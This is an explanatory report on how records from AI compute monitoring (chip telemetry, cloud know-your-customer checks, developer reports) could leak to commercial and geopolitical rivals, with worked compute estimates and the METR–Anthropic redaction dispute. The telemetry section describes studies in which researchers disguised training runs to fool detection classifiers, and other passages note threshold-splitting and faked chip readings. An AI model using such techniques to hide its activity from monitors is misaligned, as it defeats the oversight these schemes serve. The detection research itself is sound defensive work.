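# How data from AI compute monitoring could leak to commercial and geopolitical rivals

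## What compute monitoring collects, and what counts as a leak

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Compute monitoring is any arrangement that lets an outside body, such as a regulator, a cloud company or an inspectorate, learn who has AI chips, where the chips are or what their holders do with them. Since 2023 the United States has ordered some of these schemes, proposed others and abandoned a few, and researchers have sketched international ones. All of them produce records of expensive projects that companies and governments prefer to keep quiet, so the records are also valuable to competitors of the company that handed them over and to rivals of its home state.

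### Chips, FLOP and training runs

A developer is an organisation that builds AI models, such as OpenAI or Google. It makes a model through a training run, which is one very long computation over a large body of data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Most of the chips used are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images and can do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. A cluster is a large set of these chips connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one task. Clusters are expensive, and most AI development happens on ones rented from compute providers, which are usually cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud.

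The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a worked example. It lists a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies were then buying in bulk, and assumes 30% utilisation. It also cites an estimate that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that utilisation, the training run would take nearly 19 million chip-hours, which would cost about $100 million to rent at $5.60 per chip-hour. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size Amazon had recently announced, would complete the run in about 39 days and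 draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips and prices have changed since then, but the same calculation still applies.

### Why governments watch the hardware

So far, more compute has tended to mean more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts the growth in compute behind notable AI systems at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. A government that wants early notice of powerful systems therefore has a reason to track compute. It also has few alternatives, because data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can copy easily, and nobody has a good way to count talent.

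Chips are easier to monitor because of four properties that Sastry and colleagues list. Large clusters are detectable because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can lock other people out of it. They are quantifiable, as the arithmetic above shows. Their supply chain is also extremely concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. There are also relatively few chips and data centres to watch. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end data-centre AI chips, and that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

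A satellite image can show a data centre's building, cooling plant and power lines, but not which customer is training which model, or even whether the machines are doing AI work, since most large data centres also run other workloads. To learn these things, a regulator needs someone inside to keep records and hand them over, which creates a confidentiality problem.

### The records, level by level

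Monitoring can work at any of five levels, from the single chip to a visit by inspectors.

| Level | Information | Who holds it | A regime or proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Identity, owner, location; telemetry such as power draw, temperature and how busy the chip is | Chip maker and owner; the operator of any location servers | Chip Security Act (US) | Language in the defence bill before Congress |
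| Cluster | Site, capacity, network speed | Data centre operator | AI Diffusion Rule (US, 2025) | Legally in effect when last reviewed in May; not enforced |
| Provider | Customer's identity, chip-hours, chip types, billing | Compute provider | Know-your-customer rule for foreign cloud customers (US, 2024) | Proposed, not enacted |
| Developer | Training compute, plans, security measures, test results | Developer, and the regulator once it reports | Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Revoked |
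| On-site inspection | Chip counts and serial numbers, plus whatever else the visitors see | Inspectors and the body they answer to | Periodic audits, one option in the Chip Security Act | Passed in committee in March; final form unsettled |

None of these American measures was in active operation in late 2026, so most of the leaks that people fear from them would be leaks of data nobody has yet collected. (Developers do face live duties under the EU's AI Act and several US state laws.)

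The executive order had the widest reach. It required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run (one at or beyond the largest scale yet attempted) and to share the results of safety tests. They also had to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. A cluster counted as large if it sat in one data centre, had fast links between its chips and could exceed 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. In 2024 the Commerce Department built on the order by proposing to make such reports routine. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

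The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most countries, but providers could raise the cap by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The law firm Pillsbury took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, with no valid exemption from compliance.

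At the provider level, the Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. They would also have to report any transaction that they know, or have strong reason to suspect, could lead to the training of a large model with uses in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI legislation database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed in January 2024 and not enacted.

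Congress is still working on chip-level monitoring. The annual defence bill tabled in December 2026 takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to the Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The Act leaves the monitoring method open, and the amount of data collected would depend on that choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location pings, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. An attestation gives the regulator a signed statement, while a ping system creates a running record of where every covered chip is, so it matters a lot who holds that record. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central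 ping system but recommends that a government-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

Much of the data listed in the table already exists, whether or not a government asks for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that compute providers collect data on customers for billing, marketing and tuning their service. At minimum, a provider knows how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The provider can use this to guess what the customer is running, because a model that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored next to the chips. According to the paper, providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from other work and measure the compute it used, mostly with information they already have.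 They could not tell which data went into the model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

A reporting duty on providers creates little new information. It mainly gives a copy of existing records to someone who didn't have them. By contrast, much of the information in a register of chip locations across many countries would be new.

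### Privacy, trade secrets and state secrets

One confidentiality objection to compute monitoring concerns personal privacy. People do so much on computers that a record of somebody's computing can expose their health, politics or reading. Sastry and colleagues address this by proposing to leave small users out. The 2023 order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which no consumer, university laboratory or start-up was going to reach. At that level, know-your-customer checks on direct purchasers would barely affect ordinary people's privacy.

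Leaving out small users does not protect the other two kinds of secret, commercial and strategic, which are the ones at issue here. A scheme limited to the largest training runs would cover only the parties with the most to hide. Commercial secrets are facts that would help a competitor if exposed, such as the compute behind a model, the start date of the next run or the names of a cloud company's biggest customers. Strategic secrets would help a rival state, and include how much capacity a country has, where it is and which part of it the armed forces use. The paper singles out government and especially military data centres as sensitive, and notes that spies regularly target the semiconductor supply chain.

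The same figure can be useful to both commercial and geopolitical rivals. A competitor can use the size of a training run to work out the budget it needs to catch up, and a foreign government can use it to work out how many chips its own industry would need.

### Four forms of leakage

Leakage here means monitoring information reaching a rival, whether through hacking or by other means. This can happen in four ways.

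- Theft: an intruder breaks into a regulator's network and copies its file of forthcoming training runs.
- Permitted disclosure: a statute lets an agency share a developer's report with other bodies or release it on request, and a competitor ends up reading it.
- Misuse by the recipient: a cloud company has to log a customer's chip-hours, also sells AI models of its own, and lets its product team see the logs.
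- Inference: a government publishes the total compute of its AI industry, and in a country with two large developers each subtracts its own figure to get the other's.

These invented examples show why no single remedy is enough. Encryption and access controls help against an intruder, but they don't stop an agency acting within its powers, someone who works out a figure by subtraction, or an official who read a file lawfully and then took a job with a competitor.

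An inspector who comes to count chips may also see how the operator cools, connects and guards them. Anything monitoring reveals beyond what it was meant to establish is collateral information, which can leak by any of the same routes. Sastry and colleagues list this among their open research problems. They ask how severe the trade-off is between verifying the number of chips and inadvertently revealing other secrets, and what techniques might ease it.

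### Why each new recipient adds risk

The same paper gives the fullest early statement of the worry. OpenAI published far more about GPT-2 in 2019 than about GPT-4 in 2023. Leading developers now often withhold even the amount of compute a model took, because others could use that figure to work out how large an investment they would need to replicate the model. Only a select group inside the company can see some of the information a regulator might ask for. Cloud companies also disclose little about the location, capacity and running of their large data centres, and spend heavily on guarding them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that secrecy protects a company's commercial position and slows the spread of new capabilities to rival states.

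Reporting works against both, since every body that receives the information could leak it. If, for illustration, each holder of a record had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, one holder would mean a 2% risk and five would mean a risk of nearly 10%. The real situation is probably worse, because a regulator's server contains the secrets of every company that reports to it, not just one company's. The paper calls such a pool "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage", and adds that staff who move from the regulator to a competing firm, or across a border, could do substantial damage without stealing anything. The danger is greatest where reports describe how a developer achieved an advance as well as how much compute it used, since a rival could then rediscover the method faster than it would alone.

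A leak could also defeat the purpose of the monitoring. If a government collected reports to keep dangerous capabilities under control and those reports leaked, it would have helped the capabilities spread. Companies would then trust the government less and might race harder.

This argument is a forecast based on incentives. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in telling regulators that its numbers are sensitive. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this in their summary and call the suspicion healthy. But the paper mainly argues for more monitoring, and its warnings about leaks weaken that case, which makes them harder to dismiss as lobbying.

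A rival's knowledge may not always be harmful. During the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile strength (the "missile gap") created political pressure to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues use this episode to argue that countries may feel less need to race if they can see how others use their compute. They also acknowledge that transparency could sometimes make racing worse. Their argument supports disclosure that both sides have agreed to, but not theft, since only the thief learns anything and the victim may not know it happened.

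### The guardrails proposed in 2024

The paper offers five principles for limiting the harm that compute governance can do. They address more than leakage, but each bears on it.

The simplest safeguard is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from monitoring, which keeps most people's data out of the system. Another is to limit compute controls to risks so large that penalties after the event would be no remedy, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. With fewer schemes in place, fewer records would be collected.

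Regulators should also review their thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year to protect confidentiality. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, so regulators end up holding more secrets without having decided to.

Legal safeguards, preferably set in statute, include limits on what regulators may ask for and whom they may ask, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors general, judicial review, and public reports on the regulator's activities. Of these, limits on what regulators may ask for protect best against leaks, because a regulator cannot leak data it never collected. Public reports help keep the regulator honest, but they can also reveal sensitive information. If a scheme covers only a handful of companies, even aggregate figures may let each company work out something about the others.

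The remaining principle is to build privacy-preserving practices and technologies into the scheme. The simpler measures are narrow requests, secure channels and restricted access. Know-your-customer checks, for instance, could draw on chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are networked, all of which the provider can see without opening the customer's files. More ambitiously, new hardware and software might let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. That answer could be a yes or no, "perhaps just a single bit of information", in the paper's words, while the detailed evidence stayed on the developer's chips. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the information barriers of nuclear arms control, devices that confirm a warhead is what its owner declares while hiding its design.

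They attach a demanding condition, "if feasible and secure", because the regulator has to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence. One answer to "was this run above 10^26 FLOP?" reveals very little. But a regulator that may choose a new threshold for each question can narrow down the true figure by halving the range each time, and ten such answers would place a run in one of 1,024 intervals. A single-bit channel therefore protects a developer only if the rules also fix which questions the regulator may ask, and how often.

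## What a rival could learn from compute records

A rival who obtains the record behind a compliance answer gets the figures directly, without having to narrow them down question by question. Suppose one line leaks from a regulator's file, showing that a developer's latest training run used 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. The chip in this example is very nearly an H100. From these four numbers, a rival can get a fair idea of what the run cost and make a much weaker guess about the resulting model.

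### From chips to a model

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the training compute is

$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about fifteen times the estimate for GPT-4. The result is as accurate as the four inputs, regardless of what the developer used the chips for.

Getting from compute to the model takes an assumption about how developers spend it. The usual one comes from a 2022 experiment at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, whose researchers trained more than 400 language models to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. A developer can spend the budget on a bigger model, meaning one with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or on more text, which engineers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token costs about six operations per parameter. Two go on the forward pass, in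 which the model makes a prediction, and four on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The researchers found that model and data should grow in step, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind built to test it. With C for compute, N for parameters and D for tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND, \quad D \approx 20N \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \approx 120N^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx \sqrt{C/120}$$

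For the leaked run, this gives about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Taking the square root also shrinks errors. If the chips ran at 30% utilisation, the rival's compute figure is a third too high, but its estimate of the model's size is only about 15% too high.

The rule for estimating a model's size and training data from its compute is unreliable. Two developers published enough in 2024 to check it. Meta reported that it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. From the compute alone, the rule gives 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, which is wrong but usable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published details of DeepSeek-V3 that imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. For that amount, the rule gives 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 actually has 671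 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so both estimates are too low by a factor of four or more.

DeepSeek's model departs from the Chinchilla rule because it is sparse. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the six-operations formula counts only those. The rest take up memory but require almost no arithmetic, so a compute record barely reflects them. Meta's reason for departing from the rule is simpler. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a company with many users also pays each time the model answers someone. Because a smaller model is cheaper to run, it makes sense for such a company to train one for longer than the rule suggests.

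Reinforcement learning has since made the guess even less precise. In this stage the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. Much of the compute goes on producing the attempts, which takes only forward passes and can't be used to infer the size of any text dataset. If half of the leaked 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP went on reinforcement learning, a rival who applied the rule to the whole figure would overestimate the model's size by about 40%, even without making any of the other mistakes. To correct for this, the rival would need to know how the developer divided its compute between stages.

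The cost is easier to estimate. The run took 100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at smaller, specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. At those prices, the run would cost between about $590 million and $760 million to rent, compared with $1.2 billion at the $5.60 an hour in the 2024 example. These figures cover only the final run, not salaries, failed experiments or data, and a company that owns its chips or signs a long contract pays a different price. Still, a rival that knows what the finished model can do now knows roughly what it would have to spend on chips for a similar attempt. If it has 20,000 chips of the same kind, it also knows the attempt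 would take 450 days.

### Dates, places and breakdowns

Notice of a planned run is more valuable to a competitor than records of a finished one, which lose value as newer models appear. If a developer tells a regulator that a 90-day run will start on 1 March, anyone who reads the notice knows that the main computation should end around 30 May, followed by weeks or months of fine-tuning and safety tests before release. A competitor could bring its own launch forward, cut prices shortly before the new model arrives, or sign customers to long contracts before they have a reason to wait. The size of the run also hints at how large an improvement the developer is aiming for.

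A rival can sometimes learn most from what has gone wrong with a plan. If a start date slips twice while the chips sit in a warehouse, that suggests a shortage of power or network equipment, and a competitor could buy up whichever is scarce. Utilisation figures are useful to a competitor's engineers. If they get 30% utilisation from their chips and learn that another company gets 45% from the same model, they know they could do 50% more work without buying more chips, although they still have to find out how.

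Outage records reveal more about the engineering. Meta published some of its own, reporting 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, or roughly one every three hours. It traced more than three-quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta evidently thought that sharing this would do it little harm. A company about to build its first large cluster could learn from such a log which spare parts to keep in stock.

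A foreign government could combine the same log with the site's location to choose targets for sabotage, or for missiles in a war. A fault that stopped the whole cluster for a week suggests that something with no backup failed, such as a transformer or a cooling plant. Records from many sites could also be used to estimate a country's total computing capacity. A country with five clusters like the one in the example could repeat the 90-day run in 18 days if it used them all for that purpose and the work split cleanly between sites, which it might not. A rival state could use that figure to judge how quickly the country could respond to an advance elsewhere.

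### What telemetry gives away

These records are all summaries that someone could type into a form. Chip-level monitoring could collect much finer data, and researchers have recently measured how much this data reveals about a chip's activity. Most of these researchers want to help regulators catch hidden training runs, but a thief who copied the readings could run the same analysis.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. The runs covered about 150 distinct workloads (the paper's counts range from 149 to 162), including training, inference (using a finished model, for example to answer a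 question), cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific computing. A classifier built from 400 decision trees distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, and was almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings.

The pair then spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or hiding short bursts of training among long stretches of inference. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against disguises that were new to the final classifier and designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. Training is hard to disguise because the backward pass makes it use about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens.

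Rahman and Tajdari call this telemetry privacy-preserving because it involves no access to the model, its training data or the developer's code. The description is correct in that sense, which matters a great deal to a cloud customer who fears that the provider will copy its model. But a rival may want other information. With a once-a-second log from every chip in a cluster, it could count the chips that were training, see when they started and stopped, including every pause and restart, and estimate from the power draw how hard they were working. That would give it three of the four numbers in the worked example without the developer reporting any of them. The fourth, the chip's peak speed, is public. The experiments did not directly test whether a rival could do this, and none used more than eight chips at once, but it follows fairly simply from the accuracy they achieved, at least for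 a developer that isn't trying to hide.

A probe outside the chip can collect far more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200, another Nvidia data-centre chip, and took 10 million samples a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip writes the adjusted parameters back to memory at each step. The update takes less power than the rest of the step and leaves a brief dip in the trace. Four attempts to disguise training as inference cut the training speed by between 28% and 69%, and a hardened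 classifier with an extra rule for spotting the dip still detected at least 98% of the disguised training.

A regulator might want a probe like this because it works without the operator's cooperation, whereas an operator who controls the software can fake the chip's own readings. The probe would be equally useful to a spy, but someone would have to get close enough to the chip to attach it. If an inspectorate installed thousands of probes, any spy who could reach its data would no longer need to get near the chips.

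Knowing that a chip is training does not reveal what it is training, and the evidence on whether a rival could find that out is older and patchier. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of data-centre GPUs during inference and found that language models of different sizes left visibly different traces, depending on their number of layers and attention heads (units within a layer that relate words to one another). *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists earlier attacks that went further. Some used only the power readings available through Intel's and Nvidia's own software to recover a model's architecture, layer types and some of its training settings. Others, with physical access to a range of processors, recovered the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) or users' private input data. Rahman and Tajdari mention a system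 called WAVE that uses more detailed counters to identify types of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it adds at least 1,200% to the running time, which makes it impractical to leave on in a working data centre.

Removing the chip maker's counters would not remove every signal. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes inferring activity from timing and memory behaviour when a monitor can trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in.

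It is reasonable to fear that a leaked power log would expose a frontier model's architecture, but these experiments don't yet show that it would. Researchers generally worked with one chip or a handful, and often with models whose design was already public, so they knew what a right answer looked like. A frontier model runs across tens of thousands of chips, each holding a small piece of it. The evidence is even thinner at the scale of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its methods on simulated power traces rather than real measurements. There is much better support for the claim that a leaked log would expose when a developer trains and on what scale.

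The system in one study stores nine numbers per chip per second and the system in the other stores ten million, yet they are about equally good at detecting whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that they could discard all but one in 256 of their samples with little effect on accuracy. A regulator that kept the full traces would hold a lot of data that it had no use for but that an attacker might be able to exploit.

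### What anyone can already find out

A leak matters only to the extent that it adds to what a patient outsider could learn lawfully, which is already a lot. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute behind notable models, of AI chip sales and of the capacity of the largest data centres. It bases the data centre estimates on satellite images, permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially helpful because it sits outdoors and its size depends on how much heat the chips produce. Listed companies report their capital spending and large leases to investors, and local governments publish permits for substations and generators. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2025, an environmental group photographed the site from the air with a thermal camera and published how many turbines were hot.

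An outsider could rebuild much of the worked example from public sources. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, a permit for 125 megawatts of computing load suggests about 100,000 chips. Nvidia publishes the chip's peak speed. Utilisation has to be guessed, but 40% is sensible, since Meta reported between 38% and 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The outsider would still not know how long the run lasted or what share of the cluster it used. Over a full year the cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the outsider knew only that the largest run took between a tenth of that and all of it, they would have a tenfold range for compute and, after taking the square root, a threefold range for the size of the model. The leaked line would reduce the compute range to a single figure, but it would narrow the size range much less, because of sparse models and reinforcement learning.

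| Record | What outsiders can usually find | What a leak would add |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power supply | Location and approximate capacity of large civilian sites | Little, except for military or concealed sites |
| Chips | Estimates from power, sales and spending | Exact numbers, types and delivery dates |
| Finished run | Total compute, perhaps to within a factor of several | An exact figure, and so a better cost estimate |
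| Planned run | Rumours and executives' hints | Date and size, months ahead |
| Division of compute between research, training and customers | Very little | The developer's priorities |
| Outages and utilisation | Very little, unless the developer publishes them | Engineering lessons and physical weak points |

Local newspapers, planning hearings and disclosures required by securities law reveal more about an American company than about a Chinese one. A state that publishes little therefore has more to lose from a leak of its compute records than the United States does, at least for basic facts such as sites and chip numbers. Among companies, a leak would do the most harm to a developer that rents space in many buildings shared with other customers, because no single permit or photograph shows its total computing capacity.

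### What compute records leave out

Even a perfect set of records would not let a rival build the model, because the rival would still lack the algorithms (the model's design and training methods) and the data, including the tasks and scoring methods for reinforcement learning. Knowing how much compute a developer used would not be enough, since two developers who each use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP can end up with very different models.

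The best recent evidence on how much compute figures leave out comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

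A spy with access only to Anthropic's compute records would thus have missed the most important thing happening there. The records would still have had some value to a rival deciding whether to buy more chips or change its methods after seeing a competitor pull ahead. A log showing no unusual growth in compute would be a reason to change methods.

### What Anthropic kept back

METR saw much more than it could publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data that Anthropic offered, which included measures of reinforcement learning and of pretraining (the long first stage of training, on text), scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and "training compute in each domain". The last item is close to the breakdown a rival would need to correct the Chinchilla estimate.

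Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but it noted that it could hardly describe some of them without revealing what they covered. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

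Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that the Associated Press reported. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and described the difficulty of verifying METR's work as a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but saw no reason why a committee could not read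 it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic evidently puts a high value on these figures. Withholding them made a report whose conclusions it broadly accepts less convincing, and led to a public argument with members of parliament. A company that thought the numbers harmless would have had good reason to release them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The company alone decided what to redact, so it had every incentive to remove anything doubtful, and outsiders cannot check whether a given passage would really have helped a competitor or would merely have been awkward. Its willingness to let METR's staff read the material also suggests that it was more worried about publication than about a few trusted readers. (Those readers have their own attractions for the industry: one member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic during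 the process, declined it, and had a colleague without that conflict review their work.)

The case is also limited as evidence about compute rules, because METR's work was a voluntary outside assessment and no regulator received the results. The dispute is about a feared leak, and nothing in it suggests that METR leaked anything. Anthropic at first agreed to a check of how it split its compute between improving its models and making them safe, which would have been closer to a compute audit, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Most of the categories that METR could not discuss concern methods, bottlenecks and expectations. A register of chips would contain none of this information, and a bare report of chip-hours would contain very little. But a regulator that asked developers to explain how they had used their compute, or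 what they expected from the next run, would soon be collecting the kind of material that Anthropic would not show to parliament.

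## Leaks through cloud providers that also build AI

Anthropic trains its models largely in data centres run by Amazon and Google, which must know how many chips it uses, and for how long, to bill it. Both companies also build AI models that compete with Claude. Microsoft is in the same position with OpenAI, which has rented Microsoft's chips for years while Microsoft developed its own models.

Compute monitoring would give these companies a second reason to watch their customers. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records for regulators, check what customers tell the government and cut off those who break the rules. In one example, a provider withholds a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of its training run. If that provider were Google, it could confirm a competitor's plans before the run began, when the information would be most useful.

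The paper acknowledges concerns about competition but predicts little effect, because the measures would cover only the few providers and customers working at the largest scale. That is a good argument about the burden of regulation, but it is much less reassuring about leaks, because the providers compete with those same customers.

### What providers log, and what a know-your-customer duty would add

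Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where the law makes banks identify their customers, find out who owns them and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that compute providers have a similar duty for any customer whose computing reached about the amount used to train GPT-4. They expected the burden to be light, partly because a customer who wants thousands of networked chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, who therefore already know about the order.

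The table sets their proposal beside what Heim and colleagues learned about existing practice from privacy policies and interviews with six providers.

| Subject | What providers usually hold | What the duty would add | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name, billing address, payment details, users' internet addresses | Directors, board members, and anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it | Shows who is behind a new developer |
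| Scale | Types and numbers of chips, hours of use | Warnings as the customer nears the threshold | Shows that a large project is under way |
| Activity | Power draw, traffic between machines and, at some providers, how busy each chip is | A stated purpose, and checks that the use matches it | Separates training from serving customers |
| Other dealings | Little beyond the customer's own account | Details of anyone the customer sublets chips to; information from other providers | Shows how much the customer does elsewhere |

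The stated purpose is probably the most sensitive of these additions, because a provider can't tell from chip-hours alone what a developer is trying to build. Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level overview, but they also want providers to watch for use that doesn't fit it, which would be hard to do with a vague description.

Even a bare warning gives something away. Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, and the customer has the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example, which performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. The alerts arrive after

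$$\frac{0.5 \times 2 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{19}} = 250{,}000\ \text{s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.8 \times 2 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{19}} = 400{,}000\ \text{s}$$

or about 2.9 and 4.6 days. Someone who saw only the times of the two alerts could work backwards. The customer got through 30% of the threshold in 150,000 seconds, which gives the speed of the cluster, and the speed gives the starting date. Other work on the same account would blur the answer, since Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. The provider's billing staff could work all this out anyway, but the alerts would bring it to the attention of compliance staff and perhaps of a regulator.

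Mistakes in classifying customers' workloads could expose more information. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in telling training from other work might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and following up on doubtful cases. In each follow-up, a developer would have to explain its work to a cloud provider that might be a competitor.

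A developer could also avoid the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information about their customers. American antitrust law may forbid this, because competitors can use such information to fix prices or divide the market. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what the law allows, and mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. But each provider would still learn from a match that its customer was also renting from the other.

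### The American proposals

The US government originally began work on customer identification to defend against hackers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The department asked for comments that September, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed*. President Biden's 2023 AI order then extended this work to large training runs by foreign customers.

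The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed both duties in January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would also have bound foreign companies that resell American cloud services. It left the technical definition of a large model to the Secretary of Commerce, and Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the wording could cover every sufficiently large model. Providers would have had a year to comply after a final rule, but the department never issued one. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction that was the basis for the AI half of the proposal, but he left in place his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks.

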